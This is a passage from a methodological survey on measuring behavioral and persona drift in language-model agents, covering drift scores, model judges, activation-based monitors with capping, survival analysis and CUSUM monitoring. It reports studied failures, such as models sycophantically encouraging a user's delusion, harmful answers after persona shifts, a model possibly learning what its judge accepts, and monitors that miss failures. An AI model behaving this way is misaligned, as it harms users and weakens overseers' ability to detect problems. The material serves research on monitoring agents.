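The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, treated as arrows. In a toy example, u = (1, 0) and v = (0.8, 0.6) have a cosine of 0.8, so the drift score is 0.2. The score is 0 if the arrows point the same way and can't exceed 2.

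Luo and Laban calculated the area under the drift curve to summarize a whole conversation. Two runs with the same area can be different. Suppose the drift in one run is 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 at five successive checkpoints, and in another it is 0, 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0. Both have an area of 0.8, but the first agent is still moving away while the second has come back. The curves should therefore appear alongside the area.

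Luo and Laban used the measure to compare two versions of the client. One received an ordinary transcript of the conversation so far, and the other received a transcript that marked each message as its own or its partner's. The second version drifted less in all nine combinations of model and question, by 0.006 to 0.042, although one of these differences was too small to rule out chance.

It is hard to judge whether 0.042 is a lot without knowing the distance between two paraphrases of the same answer, and between the answers of two different personas. The phrase "in this situation" is also a problem, because the client has only a short description of its situation before the conversation and knows much more later. A more specific answer would then count as drift even if the client's values hadn't changed.

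### Scoring each line against the persona

A probe measures what an agent would answer if asked, not what it does in the conversation itself. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, scored the conversation directly. They had models play a patient, a student or a chat partner, and a judge model decided whether each line fitted the persona in the prompt. For a prompt P and lines r_1 to r_T, the prompt-to-line consistency is

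C = (1/T) Σ J(P, r_t)

where J is 1 if the judge finds the line consistent with the prompt and 0 if not.

One patient is Henry, a construction manager who hides frustration behind humor and thinks that talking about feelings is a waste of time. In four of his five lines he brushes off the therapist or worries about his work. In the fifth he admits that he is afraid of being exposed. The judge marked that line as inconsistent, so he scored 0.8. But a real patient like Henry might well open up after five questions from a therapist. The score counts any departure from the prompt as a failure, and Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that it may penalize justified changes.

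The score averages over the whole conversation, so it dilutes a late change. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model playing patients, the score was 0.738 in conversations of 10 lines and 0.571 in conversations of 60. If the first 10 lines of the longer conversations also scored 0.738, the remaining 50 averaged about 0.54. Longer conversations were not always less consistent, since the same model's score rose from 0.488 to 0.714 when it played a chat partner. Plotting J by line would show these changes directly.

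The researchers also tested line-to-line consistency, which compares each line with the agent's earlier lines instead of the prompt. For two models, this score rose in longer conversations while prompt-to-line consistency fell. The researchers suggest the lines that depart from the persona agree with one another. That would explain a high score for a patient who was cheerful from the start, but not for one who began depressed and then cheered up, because the formula gives a line 0 if it contradicts any earlier line. An agent's lines can agree with one another without matching its persona, so this score can't replace a comparison with the prompt.

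Abdulhai and colleagues then trained the Llama model with prompt-to-line consistency as the reward, which raised its score when playing a patient from 0.657 to 0.904. After this training, the score is weaker evidence of consistency, because the model may have learned what the judge accepts. Human ratings therefore matter more, and the researchers report that these also improved.

### Questionnaires and behavior

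A personality questionnaire is easy to repeat and score, but its results may not match what an agent does. *Best Friends, Not Forever* (Venkit, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2026) tested this with ANCHOR, an audit of AI companions, which are chatbots meant to keep a stable character and remember a shared history. The audit covers 2,008 simulated conversations, with 27 personas, nine interaction schedules, three memory settings and four models.

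ANCHOR measures identity with a 102-item questionnaire and with judgments of individual turns, and the two disagreed. How stable a persona was on the questionnaire also depended on the model, the aspect of the persona and the evaluator. A developer who relied on the questionnaire alone could therefore miss a change in how a companion treats its user, or report one that users would not notice.

In a separate test, the models correctly answered 44.4% of questions about what had happened during the conversations. On questions about the user's state, they did little better than guessing among four options. Staying in character and remembering what happened are different abilities, and a single stability score would not show which one had failed.

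*Stable Personas* (2026) also found large differences between models' questionnaire answers and their observed behavior. Models without an assigned persona rated their own ADHD symptoms at 14.7 on average, while observers who rated their conversations gave them 2.2. For one version of a persona with severe symptoms, the average self-rating was 28.2 and the average observer rating was 19.9. Some of this difference is unsurprising, because symptoms such as restlessness are hard to see in a written chat. A constant difference doesn't matter for measuring drift, as long as both scores respond to the same changes.

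Noise is a bigger problem. The self-ratings without a persona had a standard deviation of 4.45 across separate conversations, so a shift of three or four points within one conversation could mean very little.

*Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) reduces this noise by giving a questionnaire five times, with the items in a new order each time, and taking the median. It then measures how well the answers correlate with the persona's choices in imagined scenarios. A correlation alone would miss some kinds of drift. If an agent scores 4, 3 and 5 on three traits at first and 3, 2 and 4 later, the correlation between the two sets of scores is 1, although every trait has fallen.

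### How far to trust a model judge

Most of these scores depend on a model that reads the conversation and rates it. The SPASM experiments show how such a judge can mislead. Luo and Laban had Qwen-max look for echoing, in which an agent takes on its partner's role, and compared its judgments with those of human annotators. The table shows the percentage of conversations in which Qwen-max and the annotators each found echoing, for three of the nine model pairs.

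| Client and partner | Ordinary transcript, judge | Ordinary transcript, people | Relabeled transcript, judge | Relabeled transcript, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini with GPT-4o mini | 76% | 82% | 7.2% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini with DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64% | 63% | 24% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 with GPT-4o mini | 4% | 12% | 7% | 0% |

People agreed with 97.4% of the cases that the judge flagged in a sample of conversations from ordinary transcripts, but with none of those it flagged in conversations from relabeled transcripts. A judge that is right about most of what it flags when failures are common can be wrong about all of it when they are rare. For the third pair, relabeling appeared to make echoing more common according to the judge's figures, but people found the opposite. Researchers should therefore check a judge against people in every condition they compare, including early and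 late rounds.

A judge whose error rates stay the same throughout can still detect a change. Suppose it flags 86% of real lapses and 7% of acceptable replies. If the true rate of lapses rises from 0% to 10%, the measured rate rises from 7% to about 15%. Both measured rates are too high, but the increase of about 8 points is close to the true increase of 10. However, the measured rate would rise by the same amount if the agent never lapsed and the judge's false alarm rate rose from 7% to 15%, which could happen if replies in late rounds are longer or harder to follow.

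Long contexts may also affect judges. If a judge reads a whole conversation and reports whether any message contains a lapse, a longer conversation gives it more chances to be wrong. A judge with a 1% chance of a false alarm per message would wrongly flag about 18% of conversations with 20 messages. *LLM-Based Educational Simulation* avoids this problem by having three model raters each score only the latest three rounds, without seeing the persona's instructions.

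Hiding information from the judges can prevent other biases. In *A Prompt-Masked Pilot for History-Dependent Safety Degradation in Multi-Turn Conversational Agents*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues compared conversations with and without measures to keep the model grounded. They removed the system messages, the added prompts and the model's reasoning from the text shown to the judges, which made it harder for the judges to guess which version they were reading. For drift, it would also make sense to hide the round number and show the excerpts in random order, since a judge that expects a decline may score later excerpts lower for that reason alone.

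Averaging several scores from the same judge reduces random variation but leaves any consistent bias in place. ANCHOR's results depend on the evaluator, which is a reason to use judges from different developers and report their scores separately. An average would hide any disagreement between the judges about whether an agent drifted.

A judge can agree with people more often than they agree with one another and still be no more accurate than one person. Abdulhai and colleagues report that their judge agreed with people 77% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 69% of the time (their tables give 80% and 73%). If each person gives the right label 80% of the time, independently of the others, two people agree in 68% of cases (0.8² + 0.2²). The majority of a large group is almost always right, so a judge that is no better than one person would agree with the majority about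 80% of the time. The judge's average also covers very different tasks. It agreed with people 94% of the time on whether a chat partner's lines contradicted one another, but only 50% of the time on probe questions about the chat partner's persona.

### Measuring inside the model

Another approach measures the model's internal activity instead of its text. As a language model processes each token, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction in the activations that separates a model's default character, a helpful assistant, from other characters it can play. They studied Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

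The researchers first told each model to play 275 roles, such as a consultant, a ghost or a jester. The model answered 240 questions under each of five system prompts per role, which gave 1,200 answers for each role. GPT-4.1 mini sorted these by how fully the model had taken on the role, and the researchers averaged the activations over the answers in which it had fully done so. They also averaged the activations over answers in which the model behaved normally. The Assistant Axis is the average for normal answers minus the average for all the fully played roles.

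A later reply's score is then how far it lies along this axis. For example, if each reply is represented by two numbers, and normal answers average (4, 1) while roles average (1, 1), the axis points along the first number and the second doesn't affect the score. A reply at (2, 5) scores 2, which is closer to the roles' average of 1 than to the assistant's average of 4.

The researchers then had other models play users in coding, writing, therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. They ran 100 conversations per domain, each with up to 15 rounds. The models being tested stayed close to the assistant end during coding and writing, but moved well away from it in therapy and philosophy. The pattern held for all three models and all three simulated users.

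Only part of this movement may be drift. Users in therapy-like conversations may write more emotional messages over time, and a different message can call for a different reply. The content of the latest user message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis. Lu and colleagues conclude that the latest message matters more than the model's previous position, but their analysis didn't include that position, so it can't rule out an effect of the history. They could test for one with a fresh-context control, sending the model the twelfth message of a therapy conversation without the first eleven and checking whether its reply falls in the same place.

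A model's position on the axis is related to its behavior. In one test, the first round put the model in a role and the second asked for something harmful. Models that were further from the assistant end after the first round tended to give more harmful answers (correlations of 0.39 to 0.52). However, the axis doesn't show which character the model has moved toward. Models playing an angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant end, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

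To test whether position on the axis causes such behavior, the researchers used activation capping. At several layers of the network, they changed the activations h by the rule

h ← h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

where v is the axis, scaled to length 1, and τ is a minimum score. If τ is 3 and a reply scores 2, the rule raises the score to 3. If it scores 4, nothing changes. With the best settings, capping cut harmful answers to prompts designed to change the model's persona by nearly 60%, without lowering its performance on four standard tests.

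They also replayed problem conversations with capping, using the same user messages. In one, a user became convinced they had discovered a new theory of AI consciousness and mentioned that relatives were worried. Qwen originally called the user "a pioneer of the new kind of mind", but with capping it answered more cautiously and did not encourage the delusion.

This is better evidence of cause than a correlation, because the researchers changed the activations and kept the user's messages the same. It shows that the model's position on the axis affects what it writes, but not what moved it there. Capping could also make a model more cautious whether or not it had drifted. Applying the cap in the first round as well would show whether capping specifically reverses a later change.

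The method requires access to the model's activations, so outside researchers can use it only on models with downloadable weights. A company could use it on its own models, and Lu and colleagues suggest monitoring the score during deployment. The models they tested are much weaker than the strongest available and did not use reasoning, so the results may not apply to current agents.

The axis also measures only one kind of change. An agent selling a bicycle could accept lower and lower prices while remaining a polite, helpful assistant, and its score might never change. A high score can even be a bad sign if the agent is supposed to play someone else. A simulated customer that starts giving advice like a service agent has abandoned its role, but it would probably move closer to the assistant end of the axis.

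## Testing whether drift is real, when it began and what caused it

A difference between early and late rounds can come from drift, but also from chance, harder tasks, or a change in which runs are still going. This is true even of the simplest measure, the step at which each run first fails. Researchers often plot it as a survival curve, which shows the share of runs that have not failed by each step.

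### Why a falling survival curve does not prove drift

Suppose one agent has a 2% chance of failing at every step. A second agent has a 1% chance at each of the first 25 steps and a 3% chance at each of the next 25. Only the second agent gets worse, but both survival curves fall to almost the same point by step 50.

| Step | Hazard, first agent | Runs surviving | Hazard, second agent | Runs surviving |
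|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2% | 82% | 1% | 90% |
| 25 | 2% | 60% | 1% | 78% |
| 40 | 2% | 45% | 3% | 49% |
| 50 | 2% | 36% | 3% | 36% |

Counting failures at each step doesn't help either, because the count falls as fewer runs remain, even if the failure rate stays the same. Out of 1,000 runs, the first agent fails in 20 at step 1. Only about 372 runs reach step 50, and it fails in about 7 of those, which is still about 2%.

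Researchers estimate the hazard at a step by dividing the number of failures at that step by the number of runs that reached it without failing. Serval compared hazards before and after step 200.

Some runs end without failing, for example because they reach a time limit. The Kaplan–Meier method counts such runs until they end and then drops them. If 10 of 100 runs fail at step 1, another 10 stop for unrelated reasons, and 8 of the remaining 80 fail at step 2, the estimated survival after step 2 is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. The method assumes the runs that stopped were no more likely to fail than the others. If users tend to leave when an agent starts to go wrong, the estimate is too high.

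### Why a falling hazard can mislead too

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that agents have a constant hazard for each minute a person would need for the task. Ord gave up this view in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), after Gus Hamilton fitted Weibull curves to METR's data. These curves have the form

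S(t) = exp[−(t/s)^k]

where s sets the time scale. The hazard is constant if k = 1, falls if k is smaller and rises if k is larger. Hamilton's estimates of k were about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that these curves can fall even when the hazard of each task is constant or rising, because they combine tasks of different difficulty. Suppose half of the tasks have a hazard of 1% per step and half have a hazard of 10%. The combined hazard is 5.5% at step 1. By step 21, most runs of the hard tasks have failed, so the combined hazard is only 2.2%, although the hazard of each task hasn't changed. Even if the hazard of every task doubled after step 20, the combined hazard at step 21 would be 4.3%, still lower than at step 1.

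Zhao recommends running each task several times and testing the same problem at two lengths. In one experiment, Qwen3-8B started with a number and, at each step, multiplied it by one listed value and added another. Each of the 100 problems had a 48-step version and a short version with only the first 24 steps, and the model attempted each version eight times. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short version but only 573 of 800 runs of the long one.

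Even identical steps can be harder when they belong to a longer task, so comparing short tasks with long ones doesn't show how an agent changes during a run. In a later experiment, most of the effect came from the longer lists of values in the prompt, which added only 144 tokens. Asking for 48 results instead of 24 made little difference to Qwen3-8B's accuracy. Zhao tested a second model, gpt-oss-20b, on longer versions of the task, and asking for 96 results instead of 48 lowered its accuracy.

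Zhao also compared the two halves of the 48-step runs. If the hazard were constant, a model that completes 24 steps correctly with probability p would complete 48 with probability p². In the first experiment, the share of runs with all 48 steps correct was 49.5 percentage points below p², so the hazard must have risen on at least some problems. This may not be drift, because finding the 40th value in a list could be harder than finding the fourth. When the model received the second half as a new task, starting from the correct number, its error rate returned to the level of a short task. But this also shortened the lists and removed the model's earlier reasoning.

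### When agents stop waiting for a reward

*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) applied survival analysis to a version of the marshmallow test, a psychology experiment in which children can eat one treat now or wait for two. At each of up to 20 steps, an agent either waited or ate its marshmallow, and eating ended the run. The researchers varied the agents' personas, whether they saw one another's choices, and whether they had to question themselves before deciding. They ran 84,540 trajectories with eight models, all small or old by current standards.

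Agents gave up in 14,025 trajectories, about one in six. More than a third of these failures came at the very start, when the agents had little or no history that could have caused drift. This initial group was 6.2% of all agents, and the chance of giving up then averaged less than 0.7% per step. The total alone can't reveal this pattern, because it would also be consistent with a constant 0.9% chance per step.

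The models also failed at different times. GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku had a low, nearly flat hazard. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite failed mostly in the first few steps. The hazard for Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small peaked early and rose again between steps 14 and 19.

The late rise in the hazard of giving up is the best evidence of drift in this study. Mixing agents with different constant hazards can make the combined hazard fall but not rise. Giving up late is also hard to explain as sensible adaptation, because the agent has less time left to wait for the same reward. However, the prompts stated how many minutes had passed, so the model may have been imitating a person who gets tired of waiting. Giving a new session the same elapsed time without the earlier exchanges would show whether those exchanges mattered.

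To estimate the effect of each condition, Bogdanov and colleagues fitted a regression with one row for every step at which an agent was still waiting:

ln[h / (1 − h)] = α_t + Xβ

Here h is the hazard, α_t is a separate baseline for each step t, X describes the agent's model and conditions, and β contains their effects. A child persona multiplied the odds of giving up by 8.65 compared with an adult persona. If the adult's hazard at some step is 0.5%, the child's is about 4.2%. Seeing other agents' choices had almost no effect on the hazard.

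The regression assumes that each condition multiplies the odds by the same factor at every step. It can therefore show that child personas give up more often, but not that they drift more. Testing for more drift would require a term that lets the persona's effect change over time.

### Errors that create or hide drift

A run that goes wrong early often stays wrong, so its turns aren't independent evidence. Suppose a researcher measures the error rate in 10 runs of 50 turns each, and the correlation between any two turns in the same run is 0.3. The 500 turns then give as much information about the average error rate as roughly 32 independent turns would, since 500 / (1 + 49 × 0.3) ≈ 32. It is safer to calculate one number per run, such as its late error rate minus its early error rate, and analyze those 10 numbers.

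A group of agents that talk to one another should also count as one sample. In Zheng and colleagues' clone study, some groups received briefings and talked for 30 rounds, while others did neither. For the difference between these conditions on the workforce budget, analyzing individual agents gave p = 0.002, but analyzing whole groups gave p = 0.054. Adding agents to each group doesn't make up for having too few groups. With three groups in each condition, there are only 20 ways to assign the six groups to the two conditions, so an exact two-sided test can't give a p-value below 0.10, however large the difference.

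Late rounds can also differ from early ones because only some runs last that long. Bogdanov and colleagues tracked the share of other agents that each waiting agent had seen give up. This share can't fall for any one agent, but the average sometimes did, because agents that had seen many others give up were more likely to stop waiting. A changing mix of agents may also explain why the reasons given for eating the marshmallow changed. Impulse accounted for 42.6% of early failures and 16.0% of late ones. But child personas cited impulse most often and also added to the early peak in failures, so the late failures may have come from other personas. Comparing early and late failures within each combination of model and persona would reduce this problem. For measures that don't end the run, researchers can compare early and late rounds of the same runs.

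An agent can perform worse in later rounds without drifting if those rounds are harder. In Serval's ledger, records that repeated after 150 or 300 steps could occur only late in the run. When records repeated after 5 or 40 steps, the model missed 7 of 120 repeats before step 200 and 4 of 100 afterwards, so it hadn't become worse at recognizing repeats at these shorter gaps.

*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) avoided this problem by controlling the difficulty of the questions. GPT-4o mini, Llama 3 70B and Gemma 3 12B kept track of budgets, stocks and similar records over 100 turns. In conversations where the questions stayed easy, the models answered 10% to 14% of questions correctly after turn 20 when they had the full history, and 82% to 86% when they had a correct summary of the current state instead. Harder questions therefore didn't cause the drop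 in accuracy, but the amount of information to track still grew. When tasks don't depend on one another, putting them in random order is a simpler solution.

Testing many measures makes a false finding likely. If an agent hasn't changed and a researcher runs 20 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one significant result is 64%. Holm's method corrects for this by comparing the smallest of m p-values with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. Suppose three tests give 0.010, 0.030 and 0.040. The first is below 0.05/3 (0.017), but the second is above 0.05/2 (0.025), so only the first result is significant. When Serval applied Holm's method at the stricter 1% level, only 7 of 15 significant results remained.

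### Detecting when drift began

Checking for drift in every round is also repeated testing. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) accounts for this by adding up evidence over rounds and signaling drift only when the total gets large.

Suppose a developer runs a fresh-context control for the bicycle seller in each of eight rounds. In each round, the developer subtracts the seller's average demand in the original run from its average demand in the new session. Dividing by the standard deviation this difference has when there is no drift gives z_t, which is positive when the history makes the seller ask for less. The sum is

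S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + z_t − k)

where S_0 = 0 and k is an allowance that keeps small chance differences from building up. This example uses an allowance of 0.5 and signals when the sum exceeds a threshold of 4.

| Round | Standardized difference | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 6 | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| 7 | 1.9 | 3.7 |
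| 8 | 2.1 | 5.3 |

The signal comes in round 8, but the sum starts to rise in round 4. The developer couldn't have been confident of drift at that point, because a difference of 0.9 or more occurs by chance in about 18% of rounds. The usual estimate of the onset is the round after the sum was last zero, which here is round 4. Drift may have begun earlier, since differences below the allowance don't raise the sum. To locate the onset more precisely, the developer can collect more answers from the saved contexts of rounds 2 to 5, and four times as many would halve the noise.

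A lower threshold gives an earlier signal but more false alarms. The last two columns of this table are approximations for differences that are independent and normally distributed.

| Threshold | Signal in the example | Average rounds until a false alarm | Average rounds to detect a shift of one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Round 6 | 40 | 4 |
| 3 | Round 7 | 120 | 6 |
| 4 | Round 8 | 340 | 8 |
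| 5 | Round 8 | 930 | 10 |

A threshold of 4 may be fine for one negotiation, but an operator monitoring 10,000 rounds a day would get about 30 false alarms daily. *Statistical Process Control* (Bourazas, 2026) explains that the best allowance is half the shift one wants to detect, so 0.5 suits a shift of one standard deviation. A smaller allowance is better for detecting slow drift but delays detection of a sudden change.

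In a real conversation, the differences are often not independent. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) therefore suggests looking for a change in how each score depends on earlier ones. A simpler approach is to set the threshold using runs known not to drift, but these can be hard to find. In Şenol's experiment, accuracy collapsed within about 20 turns even when difficulty stayed constant, so a monitor calibrated on those turns would have used an already failing agent as its baseline. A fresh-context control avoids this problem because it provides a new baseline in every round.

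Şenol also found that a single conversation often contains too little information to detect a drop in accuracy. In simulations with a starting accuracy of 80%, accuracy had to fall by about 50 percentage points for monitors of one 100-turn conversation to detect the drop within 33 turns at least 80% of the time. Combining six conversations made a 20-point drop detectable, and combining 18 made a 10-point drop detectable.

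The choice of measure matters as much as the amount of data. As GPT-4o mini's accuracy fell from 61% to 8%, the similarity among its replies to the same prompt rose from 0.94 to 0.98. A monitor that treated similar replies as a sign of reliability would have missed the failure. Agreement among the final answers fell from 0.79 to 0.64, but slowly and long after most of the accuracy was gone.

### Finding the cause by replay

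Once a developer knows when the drift began, they can replay the run from a later round with one part of the history changed. Changing several parts at once can fix the problem without showing what caused it. Şenol's correct summary, for example, shortened the context, removed the model's replies and supplied the right state.

The table lists changes that help distinguish the proposed causes. In each case, drift means the difference from a fresh-context control that remains after the change. Every edited version should still include the facts relevant to the decision.

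| Change to the history | Compare with | Result | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the agent's errors | An unedited replay | Fewer errors on later, unrelated steps | Self-conditioning |
| Replace the agent's replies with neutral text of the same length | An unedited replay | Drift shrinks | The agent's replies, through their content or because the agent wrote them |
| Keep the replies but attribute them to another agent | The same replies attributed to the agent | Drift shrinks | Own-history deference |
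| Replace the whole history with filler of the same length | A new session without filler | Drift remains | Accumulated text |
| Restate the goal | A neutral message of the same length | Drift shrinks | Instructions losing influence |
| Replace the partner's messages with neutral ones that contain the same facts | An unedited replay | Drift shrinks | Influence from the partner |

Each version needs many replays, and replays of the unedited version show how much the result varies by chance. Li and colleagues, who developed Turn Surgery, point out that a replay that reuses the recorded user messages can't show how the user would have reacted to different replies. To include that effect, the developer has to let a live or simulated user continue the conversation from the edited point.

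Correcting errors is a fair test only if the corrections still match the state of any files or databases and don't supply the answer to the next step.

Restating the goal can also mislead. *ContextEcho* (2026) studied long coding sessions in which models moved away from their usual assistant persona. A short exchange that restated the persona brought it back, but also made the models more compliant in general. A developer should therefore try the same reminder in a new session. If the reminder changes behavior as much there, it isn't specifically reversing drift.

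The effects of different changes don't have to add up to the total drift. Suppose the bicycle seller asks for $240 with its history and $280 in a new session, so the drift is $40. Replacing the seller's earlier replies with neutral ones raises its price by $28, to $268, and replacing the buyer's messages with neutral ones raises it by $22, to $262. Together these gains come to $50, which is more than the drift. This can happen if the buyer's pressure led the seller to make concessions and the seller then imitated them, because removing either the pressure or the concessions would undo some of the same drift. Making both changes in one replay would show how much the two effects overlap.

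If none of the changes reduces the drift, the developer should check whether the summary in the fresh-context control left out a relevant fact.
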